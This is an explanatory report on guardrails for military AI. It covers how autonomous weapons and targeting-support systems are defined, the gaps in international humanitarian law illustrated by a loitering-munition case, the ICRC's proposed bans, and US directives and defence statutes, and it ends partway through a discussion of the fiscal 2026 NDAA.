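# Guardrails for military AI: what they would need to contain and where existing law falls short on autonomous weapons and nuclear decisions

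## What military AI guardrails are and which systems they cover

A military AI guardrail is a rule or technical measure that limits what armed forces may do with artificial intelligence or controls how they do it. Examples include a ban on a kind of weapon, a requirement that officers approve each strike, a software lock that keeps a drone inside a set area, and a clause in a supplier's contract.

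Armed forces already use AI to find targets. The US Defense Department and Google launched Project Maven in 2017 to automate target recognition in battlefield data, and Israel has deployed two systems, Lavender and Gospel, that help its forces pick targets from satellite imagery, intercepted communications and drone footage. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study group's report from the Belfer Center, describes both cases and finds several overlapping non-binding frameworks on military uses of AI but no global agreement. The UN General Assembly's December 2025 resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirms that international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict) and human rights law cover autonomous weapons. States have not agreed on whether more specific rules are also needed.

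### Three uses of AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who launches it may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, according to the news outlet Anews's report on the UN talks.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions, which a person then approves or rejects. Two examples are Lavender and Gospel, which recommend targets for separate weapons to strike.

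States can also use AI in nuclear command, control and communications, meaning the people, sensors, networks and procedures they rely on to detect a nuclear attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The AI might sort satellite and radar data for signs of a launch, or advise on a response. Unal and Richard, analysts at the UN's disarmament office, warned in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024) that AI in nuclear systems could create new vulnerabilities and new ways for a conflict to escalate.

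The uses deserve separate treatment because they go wrong in different ways. A faulty autonomous weapon hits the wrong thing. A faulty targeting tool leads people to approve wrong targets, possibly hundreds of times before anyone notices, and a faulty early-warning tool may falsely warn a government of an attack. The software can be nearly the same in all of them. Unal and Richard give the example of AI that reads surveillance imagery, which one office can use to watch for movements of hostile forces and another to choose what to bomb. A rule that names a technique, such as image recognition, would therefore cover both, so a drafter who wants to restrict only the choice of bombing targets has to name that use.

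### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about human control borrow a vocabulary from engineering. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. A target-recommendation tool works this way when its operators follow the procedure. The software combines its data and proposes a target, which an officer must accept before anyone orders a strike. The approval's effectiveness depends on what the officer can check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, can reduce the approval to a formality even though the system is still described as having a human in the loop.

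With a human on the loop, a person supervises the system and can stop it. The standard case is a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode. Radar detects an incoming missile, the gun's computer tracks it and classifies it as a threat, and the gun fires without anyone pulling a trigger while the crew supervise. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, uses the term "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". It treats these guns leniently when they defend a crewed ship or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one and also leave the supervisor the least time to intervene.

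A weapon with a human out of the loop completes its attack without anyone approving or supervising it. One example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s that flies over an area, searches for radar signals and dives into their source. People decide whether and where to launch it, but they do not choose which radar it destroys.

These labels describe ways of operating, and one machine may have several. A loitering munition may shift between human-authorised and machine-executed attack during its missions, as Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. The labels also don't match US policy, although officials often talk as if they did. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* found that "human in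 the loop" never appears in the 2012 version of the directive. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update at the Pentagon, was still correcting the same mistake in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the level depends on the weapon and the mission. Many other states and most campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which requires a person to have enough understanding, time and power to decide on an attack and answer for it.

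### Why autonomy does not require AI

The Harpy needs no machine learning. It carries out a fixed instruction on its own, roughly "if you detect this kind of signal, attack its source". A naval mine with a magnetic trigger is even simpler. Autonomy depends on whether a person or the machine picks the target at the moment of attack. AI is one way for a machine to pick a target, but a military can also use AI with no autonomy in the weapon, as with Lavender.

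The method a system uses to choose targets still matters for safety. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the older systems predictable because their tracking functions are simple. A learned model can fail in ways its users do not expect. In their example, developers train a targeting model on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe, and it then performs poorly in the tropics. They propose regulating systems that need machine learning to work and in which that learning contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. This definition would cover Lavender but not the original Harpy. It suits people worried about unreliable models better than those who object to machines choosing targets by any method, because it would leave out a crude sensor that cannot tell a bus from an armoured car.

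### The disputed edges of the definition

Most official definitions start from autonomy. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the earlier text said "human operator", but the change makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a description of these weapons. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.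 A system counts even if its users employ it only to damage objects, despite the word "lethal" in the group's title.

One problem with the definition is the verb "identify." *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that delegations at the September 2025 session worked through wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on these functions. Each verb joined by "and" adds a condition that a weapon must meet to fall under the definition. If an officer identifies a column of vehicles as hostile and a munition chooses which vehicle to hit, a government could argue that the definition does not apply because a human did the identifying.

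A second difficulty is whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by what its makers intend. The experts chose capability. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made this explicit shortly before the group adopted its final report in September 2026. He said that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. On that reading, a drone with an autonomous mode is an autonomous weapon even if its owner promises never to use that mode. The Pentagon relies more on intention, defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected.

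Washington classes most guided missiles as semi-autonomous. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, critics object that broad definitions could cover heat-seeking missiles and naval mines. The Pentagon's directive explicitly excludes mines. It classes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target without further guidance from the shooter, as semi-autonomous only if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The classification therefore depends partly on the crew's conduct, so inspectors can't confirm it from the missile alone.

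The two approaches treat groups of targets in nearly the same way. Under the directive, an operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but a model of tank is too general to count as a selection. In den Bosch drew the same distinction in his statement. If the attackers themselves pick out a formation, the choice is human, but if they specify a class of objects and the machine decides which to strike, the weapon still falls within the definition. Without that distinction, almost any state could avoid the rule by claiming that its officers had "selected" every tank in the country.

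### Four instruments and who can change them

A guardrail needs a legal or administrative vehicle, and the choice decides how easily someone can remove it later.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and no government can rewrite it alone. But treaties are hard to make. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters, counted 128 states that had to agree by consensus on even a non-binding text. According to Anews, the CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years and did not settle whether the result will be binding. A treaty also does not bind states that stay outside it. Türkiye accepted the experts' passage on legal reviews of new weapons only to the extent of its own obligations, noting that it has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which contains the treaty duty to conduct these reviews.

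A legislature makes a statute and can amend it. In the United States, the natural place for military AI guardrails is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law. Lawmakers can also leave the military out of an AI law. The European Union's AI Act excludes technology intended exclusively for military use.

Internal policy is the quickest guardrail to write and to withdraw. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the current Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, replacing the 2012 version, and a successor could replace hers without a vote in Congress. Presidential orders are no more durable. Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety in 2025. Directive 3000.09 also binds only the Defense Department, and Human Rights Watch observed that it does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using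 armed drones.

A contract binds a government and a supplier, and ordinarily neither can change its terms alone. Unal and Richard suggest that states use contracts to make defence companies carry out legal reviews of their products. A supplier may also use a contract to restrict what the buyer does with its software. A company's published usage policy is weaker because the company can rewrite it unless a contract fixes the terms. Google, Meta and OpenAI once banned military use of their models, but the Belfer Center group reports that they have since dropped the bans. A contract also does not stop the buyer from going to a competitor that imposes fewer restrictions.

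### The parts of a complete guardrail

Presenting the final report at the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch described elements that begin with a characterisation of the weapons, continue with prohibitions and human control, and end with precautions and accountability. This order makes sense because nobody can judge a prohibition before knowing what it covers. A complete guardrail also needs separate provisions on records and exceptions, which gives seven parts.

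1. Covered systems: a definition, with any exclusions named. The Pentagon's exclusions from its directive include mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms.
2. Prohibitions: what no amount of supervision makes acceptable. The GGE on LAWS draft bars the use of weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. In the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the organisation asked for a further ban on autonomous weapons that target people.
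3. Human control: who decides what, with which information and within which limits. The draft lists restrictions on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, along with a means of deactivating the weapon in time.
4. Testing: evidence, before use and after each significant change, that the system performs as its users expect in realistic conditions, together with a legal review.
5. Records: data from which an investigator can reconstruct what the system detected, what it proposed or did, and who approved it. The December 2025 draft asks states to investigate and report incidents but contains no express duty to log individual attacks.
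6. Exceptions: who may suspend which requirement, and on what grounds. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of "urgent military need".
7. Enforcement: who checks compliance and what follows a breach. The draft leaves this to each state's own internal mechanisms.

Each part also needs a verb, and the choice of verb can determine whether the part is kept. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcripts, the chair explained why he had removed a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have.

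### A scope exercise

Suppose a draft begins, "This rule applies to weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention." This wording is close to both the American and the CCW versions. Applying it to the systems above gives these results.

| System | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Yes | It selects and fires by itself; the crew's power to stop it does not change that |
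| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Yes | Nobody chooses the particular radar; the absence of AI is irrelevant |
| Homing missile fired at a ship that an officer chose | No | A person selected the target |
| Target-recommendation software | No | It proposes, and a person approves the attack |
| AI that sorts nuclear early-warning data | No | It is not a weapon, and its output is a warning |

The definition covers only the first of the three uses. An army could therefore fully comply while its officers approve machine-generated targets faster than they can check them. However strict the later parts of the rule are, they would apply to the recommendation software only if engineers connected it to a gun and removed the approval step. Directive 3000.09 has a similar gap. It covers software that cues targets to an operator as part of a weapon system, but the Pentagon excludes systems that are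 not weapon systems, which may well include a targeting program on a headquarters server.

Even a computer authorized to launch nuclear missiles when its sensors report an attack might fall outside a definition of autonomous weapons that covers only systems that "select" targets. If planners chose the targets years earlier, the computer would determine only when to strike, so a government could argue that it does not "select" anything. An instrument under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has the additional problem that the treaty deals with conventional weapons.

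A drafter can widen the definition to include any software that contributes to a decision to use force. This would cover the targeting tools, but it may also cover weather forecasts and map software unless the drafter specifies how direct the contribution must be. I think it is better to write a separate rule for each use, mainly because the uses need different control provisions. Requiring a person to approve each attack constrains a loitering munition, but it comes too late for an early-warning system, because a false alarm reaches the person deciding before there is any attack to approve.

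## What international law already requires of autonomous weapons

No treaty in force regulates autonomous weapons as a class. The nearest equivalents are the agreements on landmines, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Otherwise, autonomous weapons fall under the rules that apply to all attacks. The fullest statement of those rules is *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

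Three principles of international humanitarian law matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction separates lawful targets from unlawful ones. Proportionality limits the civilian harm an attacker may expect to cause. The rules on precautions set out the care an attacker must take before and during an attack.

### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye have not signed it. The treaty itself therefore does not bind some of the countries most active in developing autonomous weapons.

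Customary law does bind states that have not joined the Protocol. It consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required, and it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states. The ICRC's study of customary law contains counterparts to the Protocol's rules on distinction, proportionality, precautions and the protection of people who surrender, but the content is not always identical. Under the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must presume that he is. Under the customary rule, as the ICRC describes it, the attacker must assess whether there are enough indications to justify attacking. The study is the ICRC's reading of state practice, and the US government objected to its methods in 2006. Anyone who cites the Protocol to an American official should be ready to show that customary law contains the same rule.

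These rules apply only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, human rights law is stricter and generally permits lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. *How to Make Military AI Governance More Robust* (Rosen, 2024) warns that the exceptional rules of war could become the default for military AI wherever governments use it, including in intelligence operations far from any battlefield. A UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024 called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it did not explicitly address military or intelligence uses.

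### A hard case: the munition over the wood

Suppose an officer sends a munition to loiter for two hours over a wood that an enemy platoon holds. Its software searches for people carrying rifles and for the utility trucks that supply them, and the munition dives at whatever matches. The officer sees no civilians when she launches it. After forty minutes, several fighters put down their rifles and raise their hands. Half an hour later, families fleeing a nearby town drive into the wood in trucks of the same shape.

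A lawyer judging this case has to decide when the attack began. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition doesn't settle whether a weapon capable of five strikes carries out one attack or five, or whether an attack starts at launch or when a target sets off the sensor. Lawyers and governments disagree about both points. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack but says they all begin when the weapon is activated, because people can make legal assessments only before then. It supports this view with the rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

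If the attack began only when the sensor found a target, the duties to plan and verify would arise when no human was taking part. On the ICRC's reading, before launch the officer must judge every strike the munition might make anywhere in the wood during the two hours, and allow for changes she could reasonably foresee.

### Distinction

Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives. They may direct operations only against military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but a utility truck meets it only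 while the enemy is using it.

Fighters are lawful targets until they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. Article 41 protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless, as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Once the fighters in the wood raise their hands to surrender, the law forbids attacking them, but the munition may not detect the change. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and a soldier about to shoulder one can look alike to a sensor. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate.

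The article covers anyone who is recognised as *hors de combat* or who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such. The officer could argue that nobody was in a position to recognise the surrender, so nobody broke the rule. Her critics could answer that she created that situation by sending a weapon that cannot recognise surrender against people who might well surrender. The text doesn't settle the point. The ICRC comes close to the critics' view on large-scale use. It considers that releasing swarms of such weapons against people could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which Article 40 prohibits.

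The danger to the families in their trucks raises the question of whether the launch was an indiscriminate attack. Article 51 prohibits attacks that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, as well as attacks with weapons that she cannot aim at one or whose effects she cannot limit as the law requires. Whether the launch was lawful therefore depends heavily on what the officer could expect at the time. If refugees were already using a road through the wood, she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, and the ICRC would call the launch indiscriminate. If the town was quiet and the fighting far away, the launch may have been lawful even though the munition later killed a family.

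Customary law separately bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody could use them lawfully in their normal or expected circumstances. The same munition might pass that test because an army intends to use it over a fenced-off stretch of desert, yet still be unlawful to use over this wood.

### Proportionality

Even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected harm to civilians "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol contains no formula for this comparison. The attacker makes the comparison before the attack, using the information reasonably available, so severe harm to civilians does not by itself prove a violation.

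In the wood, the expected civilian harm and the military value of the strike both change after launch. At first the officer expects almost no civilian harm, and destroying a supply truck has military value. By the time the families arrive and park beside the truck, part of the platoon has surrendered and the truck is worth less, while a strike on it could kill them. The munition does not reassess the balance, so its user must have considered such changes before launch, along with indirect effects such as the loss of a water supply when a strike damages a pumping station.

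States also disagree about how much of the fighting to consider when weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage. The United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and several others weigh the advantage expected from an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form one concerted operation with defined limits, such as loitering munitions hitting separate radars to break a single air-defence system. Unrelated strikes need separate assessments, so the officer could not justify the deaths of a family in one truck by the value of a mortar that the munition had destroyed elsewhere in the wood.

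### Precautions in attack

Article 57 contains the most detailed duties. People who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are lawful, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm. They must call off or suspend the attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. They must also give civilians effective warning of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

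If the officer has a video link and an abort command, she must stop the munition from striking when she sees the families arrive. Without a link, their arrival does not become apparent to anyone before the explosion, so the duty to cancel, read alone, would favour armies that build weapons they cannot watch.

The duty to choose suitable weapons counteracts this. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another available weapon would have allowed, so the officer may have to send a remotely piloted drone instead. A timer that switches the munition off does not meet her obligations by itself. But if the enemy is jamming radio links and the army has no other suitable weapon, she can argue that supervision was not feasible. She would still have to satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality.

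### Does the law lag behind the weapons?

According to Rosen, the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia have repeatedly said that international humanitarian law is sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. She largely agrees, because AI does not change states' obligations. Chang (2025), however, argues in *Taming the Terminator* that existing treaties are insufficient because states designed their principles for weapons under human control. The argument that the law lags has four premises, and defenders of existing law have a reply to each.

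The critics first point to the kind of judgment the rules demand. In an example the ICRC uses, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same behaviour whatever his motive, but the law treats him differently depending on why he is stealing. If he wants the weapons for himself, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities and is a lawful target while he does so. Chang also cites Sullivan and Ricket on "black-box" targeting models, whose outputs even their developers cannot explain. They consider such models a poor match for rules that depend on context and subjective judgment.

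Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law has only ever required this judgment from people. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* takes the position that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose obligations on persons, so the weapon need not determine whether its target is lawful. Some targets also require much less interpretation than others. For example, the ICRC accepts that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of a particular type of enemy submarine. The need for contextual judgment rules out many uses of autonomous weapons near people, but it does not rule out all uses.

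The next premise, which nobody seriously disputes, is that the duties fall on the people who plan and decide upon attacks. Defenders answer critics by arguing that whoever launches the weapon already has these duties, so states do not need a new treaty to impose them. Schmitt and Thurnher, then at the US Naval War College, argued along these lines in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They wrote that people exercise the required judgment when they set the weapon's limits and when they decide to launch it in particular conditions.

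Article 57 is difficult to apply when several people shape a single strike. Engineers may write the target profile months in advance, a staff officer may set the search area, and a lieutenant may launch the munition. The article covers the lieutenant and probably the staff officer. It is harder to say that the engineers planned the attack, because nobody had conceived of it when they wrote the profile.

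The critics argue that delegation means the lieutenant cannot foresee which truck will trigger a strike, or when and where. Prediction is harder when software keeps learning after launch, or when members of a swarm interact in ways their designers did not anticipate.

Defenders of existing law answer that it already prohibits attackers from using a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee well enough. The ICRC reads the law the same way. It compares using such a weapon to blind firing, and considers those that rely on machine learning likely to be indiscriminate by nature. Unpredictability is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the law. Defenders can add that artillery crews have long shelled trenches without knowing exactly whom they would hit, though the comparison is imperfect because those crews choose which trench to shell and when to fire.

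The last premise is that no rule fixes how much foresight or control an attacker needs. The Protocol requires "feasible" precautions and prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm, but it sets no maximum search time or area and no minimum level of supervision. One army could in good faith limit autonomous search near a town to ten minutes, while another allows ten hours. The ICRC reports that states hold different views on which limits follow from existing law. Rosen largely accepts that the law is sufficient, but she calls clear agreement on how it regulates military AI a myth.

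Defenders of the existing standards may concede that they are vague but not that this is a fault. Commanders already apply words such as "excessive" to air strikes, and a fixed limit might forbid an autonomous weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternative. Rosen prefers to fill in the detail through policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct, partly because she sees little prospect of a treaty. She also reports Kenneth Payne's argument that if AI could give an adversary a decisive advantage, the most responsible course may be to add nothing to existing law.

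The critics' strongest premise of the four is that a standard is missing. The law plainly binds whoever launches the munition over the wood, and it already forbids the most reckless launches. But while the standards for air strikes draw on decades of practice, armies have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships in places without civilians, so there is little experience to show what "feasible" means for a machine searching near a town. A new rule would therefore add most by specifying how long a weapon may search, over what area and for which targets, and would add very little if it only repeated the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

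### Who answers for an unlawful killing

If an autonomous weapon kills fighters who had raised their hands in surrender, critics say there may be no one to hold criminally liable for deaths the law was meant to prevent. They call this a responsibility gap.

War crimes normally require a guilty state of mind. Under Article 85 of the Protocol, attacking civilians is a grave breach, and so a war crime, only if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. For an indiscriminate attack, the attacker must also know that it will cause excessive civilian loss. For an attack on someone who has surrendered, the attacker must know that the person is *hors de combat*. The officer who launched the munition forty minutes earlier did not know that it would cause excessive civilian loss or hit someone who had surrendered.

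The outcome is less certain if she was reckless, meaning that she saw a serious risk and took it anyway. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly. The International Criminal Court's statute has a stricter default rule, under which the accused must mean to cause the result or be aware that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who read test reports of the munition diving at civilian trucks and then launched it beside a refugee road might be convicted under the tribunal's approach but not under the statute.

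Defenders argue that the same problem arises with human gunners. A gunner who honestly mistakes a family's truck for a military one is not a war criminal either, and national military law can punish any carelessness as a lesser offence. The critics' strongest reply is that prosecutors could charge a gunner who sees someone raise their hands in surrender and fires anyway, but if an autonomous munition strikes that person, there may be no one whose knowledge makes the killing a crime.

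Command responsibility does not require prosecutors to prove that the superior wanted the crime. Under Article 86, superiors can be liable for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening or about to happen, and they failed to take all feasible measures against it. But the rule applies only if a subordinate commits a breach, and a munition is equipment, not a subordinate. Chang cites Margulies, who argues that weapons operating without specific human authorisation create accountability gaps, and Gunawan and colleagues, who question whether command responsibility can apply to weapons with a human out of the loop.

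Defenders of the doctrine of command responsibility respond that it still governs relations between people. A colonel who learns that her lieutenants are sending munitions over refugee roads must stop them. The lieutenants are directly responsible for their own launches, whatever the status of the machine.

A state is responsible for its armed forces even when no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its forces and liable to pay compensation where appropriate. In general, a claimant does not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, but there must still be a violation. If the officer's launch was lawful given what she could foresee, the state can argue that it owes the victims nothing. Victims may also have nowhere to bring a claim. The Protocol created a fifteen-member fact-finding commission, but it can investigate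 only if both states have accepted its authority or the accused state consents.

The two sides reach different conclusions because they ask different questions. Defenders ask whether some human had legal duties when the weapon was launched, and there is always such a person. Critics ask whether a court could convict anyone of a killing that would have been a crime if a soldier had carried it out knowingly, and sometimes it could not. This leaves a fairly narrow gap, covering launches made carelessly or in good faith that kill someone the law protects. Governments could reduce it through national law by naming one officer as responsible for each launch and making it an offence to launch outside the conditions in which the weapon was tested.

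### The Martens clause

Some opponents of autonomous weapons rely on the Martens clause, which first appeared in the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare and is now in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. In cases that treaties do not cover, the clause keeps people under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

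Some argue that letting a machine decide to kill a person offends humanity and public conscience, so the law already condemns it even if no treaty mentions it. According to L'Osservatorio's account of a meeting on the ethics of these weapons, humanitarian agencies based their objections on the loss of human agency and dignity and the erosion of moral responsibility. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans by machines a moral line that states should not cross.

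The Martens Clause is a weak basis for turning moral objections to autonomous weapons into a legal ban. Lawyers disagree about whether it can ban a weapon by itself or is only a reminder that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. The International Court of Justice referred to the clause in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons but did not derive a complete ban from it. Governments that consider existing law sufficient can also argue that the clause does not apply because that law already covers autonomous weapons.

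Public conscience is hard to measure, too. Anews reports an ICRC statement that 163 states backed a call in 2026 to negotiate an instrument on these weapons. That is evidence of widespread concern, but a government may vote to negotiate a ban because it thinks none exists yet. The clause gives negotiators a reason to write a prohibition, but it can't adequately replace one.

### The ICRC's two prohibitions and its restrictions

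The ICRC has asked for a new treaty since May 2021, when it recommended binding rules to preserve "sufficient human control and judgement", according to its *Autonomous weapons*. In its March 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC acknowledged that existing law constrains these weapons and bans some of them, but argued that the law does not answer all the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions they raise.

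It proposes to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal follows from the principle of distinction, because a user who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit the harm. The ban would apply whether the unpredictability came from the weapon's design or the circumstances of its use.

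The ICRC would also prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A lawful target can become a protected person within seconds, and the ICRC doubts that a general target profile could ever capture all the ways in which people surrender, collapse or flee. It also objects on ethical grounds to machines targeting humans. The precedent is landmines, which states restricted in 1980 and more tightly in 1996. Most states then concluded that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

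All other autonomous weapons would face restrictions, each linked to a difficulty in applying existing law.

| Proposed restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships | Their status is unlikely to change between activation and strike, and sensors can distinguish them more easily from civilian objects |
| Limits on duration and area | The longer the search and the larger the area, the likelier it is that conditions will change after the user's assessment |
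| Limits on the number of engagements | The user has fewer possible strikes to assess in advance |
| Use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present | This reduces the risk of hitting civilians and of a proportionality judgment going out of date |
| Effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate in time | The user can cancel or suspend an attack that becomes unlawful |
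| Self-destruction or self-neutralisation where supervision is not feasible | The weapon does not remain dangerous after its military purpose has ended |

The ICRC presents these proposals as grounded in existing law, but some go well beyond it. The ban on unpredictable weapons largely restates the prohibition of indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The ban on targeting people is new, because combatants who are still fighting are lawful targets. The ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. The Protocol also allows attacks on objects that are military by location, purpose or use, and it permits some incidental civilian harm. A government satisfied with existing law can fairly object that the ICRC's treaty would forbid attacks that are legal now. The ICRC answers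 that states have often restricted weapons whose use was sometimes lawful, because the wider risks outweighed the military benefit.

It also argues for acting early, citing blinding lasers, which states banned before any army had used them in battle. Lena Trabucco, in an essay for the Hoover Institution, is less hopeful, citing the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Many colonial powers claimed that the ban applied only to wars among Europeans, and enforcement was weak. She also writes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Her warning applies most to the proposed limits on attacking vehicles and other equipment, because armies already use loitering munitions for this. The proposed ban on targeting people may be easier to obtain if the ICRC is right that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects.

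Under the ICRC's proposals, the officer could not have sent her munition over the wood, because it targeted people as well as trucks that were military only by use. She could still send one against the platoon's tanks if its effects were predictable, no civilians or civilian objects were present, and the search was short and confined to a small area. She would also need to be able to stop it in time, unless it could destroy or disable itself.

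## What national law requires, and what rests on policy or contract

A rule such as "An officer must approve each strike that the software proposes" could appear in a statute, a directive or a supplier's contract. Where it appears determines how easy it is to remove and whether anyone outside the executive branch can make the armed forces obey it.

Enforcement from outside the executive branch is rarer than the number of rules suggests. American courts generally hear a claim only if the violation injured the claimant personally, and judges are reluctant to second-guess military operations. Congress enforces most defence statutes itself, through hearings, budgets and votes on nominations. Prosecutors can charge Americans with war crimes, but they work for the executive, and the president can pardon anyone convicted in a federal or military court.

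| US instrument | Who can revoke it | Who outside the executive can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence statutes, including the fiscal 2026 NDAA | Congress, by passing another law | Congress; courts only rarely |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Defense Department's leaders, or the president by order | Nobody directly, though Congress receives reports |
| National security memorandum on AI, October 2024 | President Trump revoked it in June 2026 | Nobody |
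| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | The Secretary of Defense or the president | Nobody |
| Presidential memorandum, 5 June 2026 | The president | Nobody |
| Contract with a supplier | Both parties together; the government can usually also end it for its own convenience | The supplier, in court |

### What Congress has enacted

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. Many promote faster adoption of AI, while others order officials to write standards or inform Congress. None of the provisions they analyse in detail bans a type of weapon or specifies how much control a person must have.

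Section 1061 deals most directly with autonomous weapons. It requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver of Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2024 act already required a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, and the fiscal 2025 act required yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon approves and deploys. These duties depend on the directive but do not require the Pentagon to keep it. The Pentagon could abolish the senior review and still comply by briefing Congress within 30 days.

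Section 1533 requires a team of Pentagon technology officials to write a common framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department must use it to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. Congress set no minimum performance standard. It also defined a major system as one that at least 500 people in the department use in a year, so the duty to assess might not cover a targeting model used by forty analysts at one headquarters, even if they plan many strikes with it. Basumallik and colleagues make the same point about powerful systems with few users.

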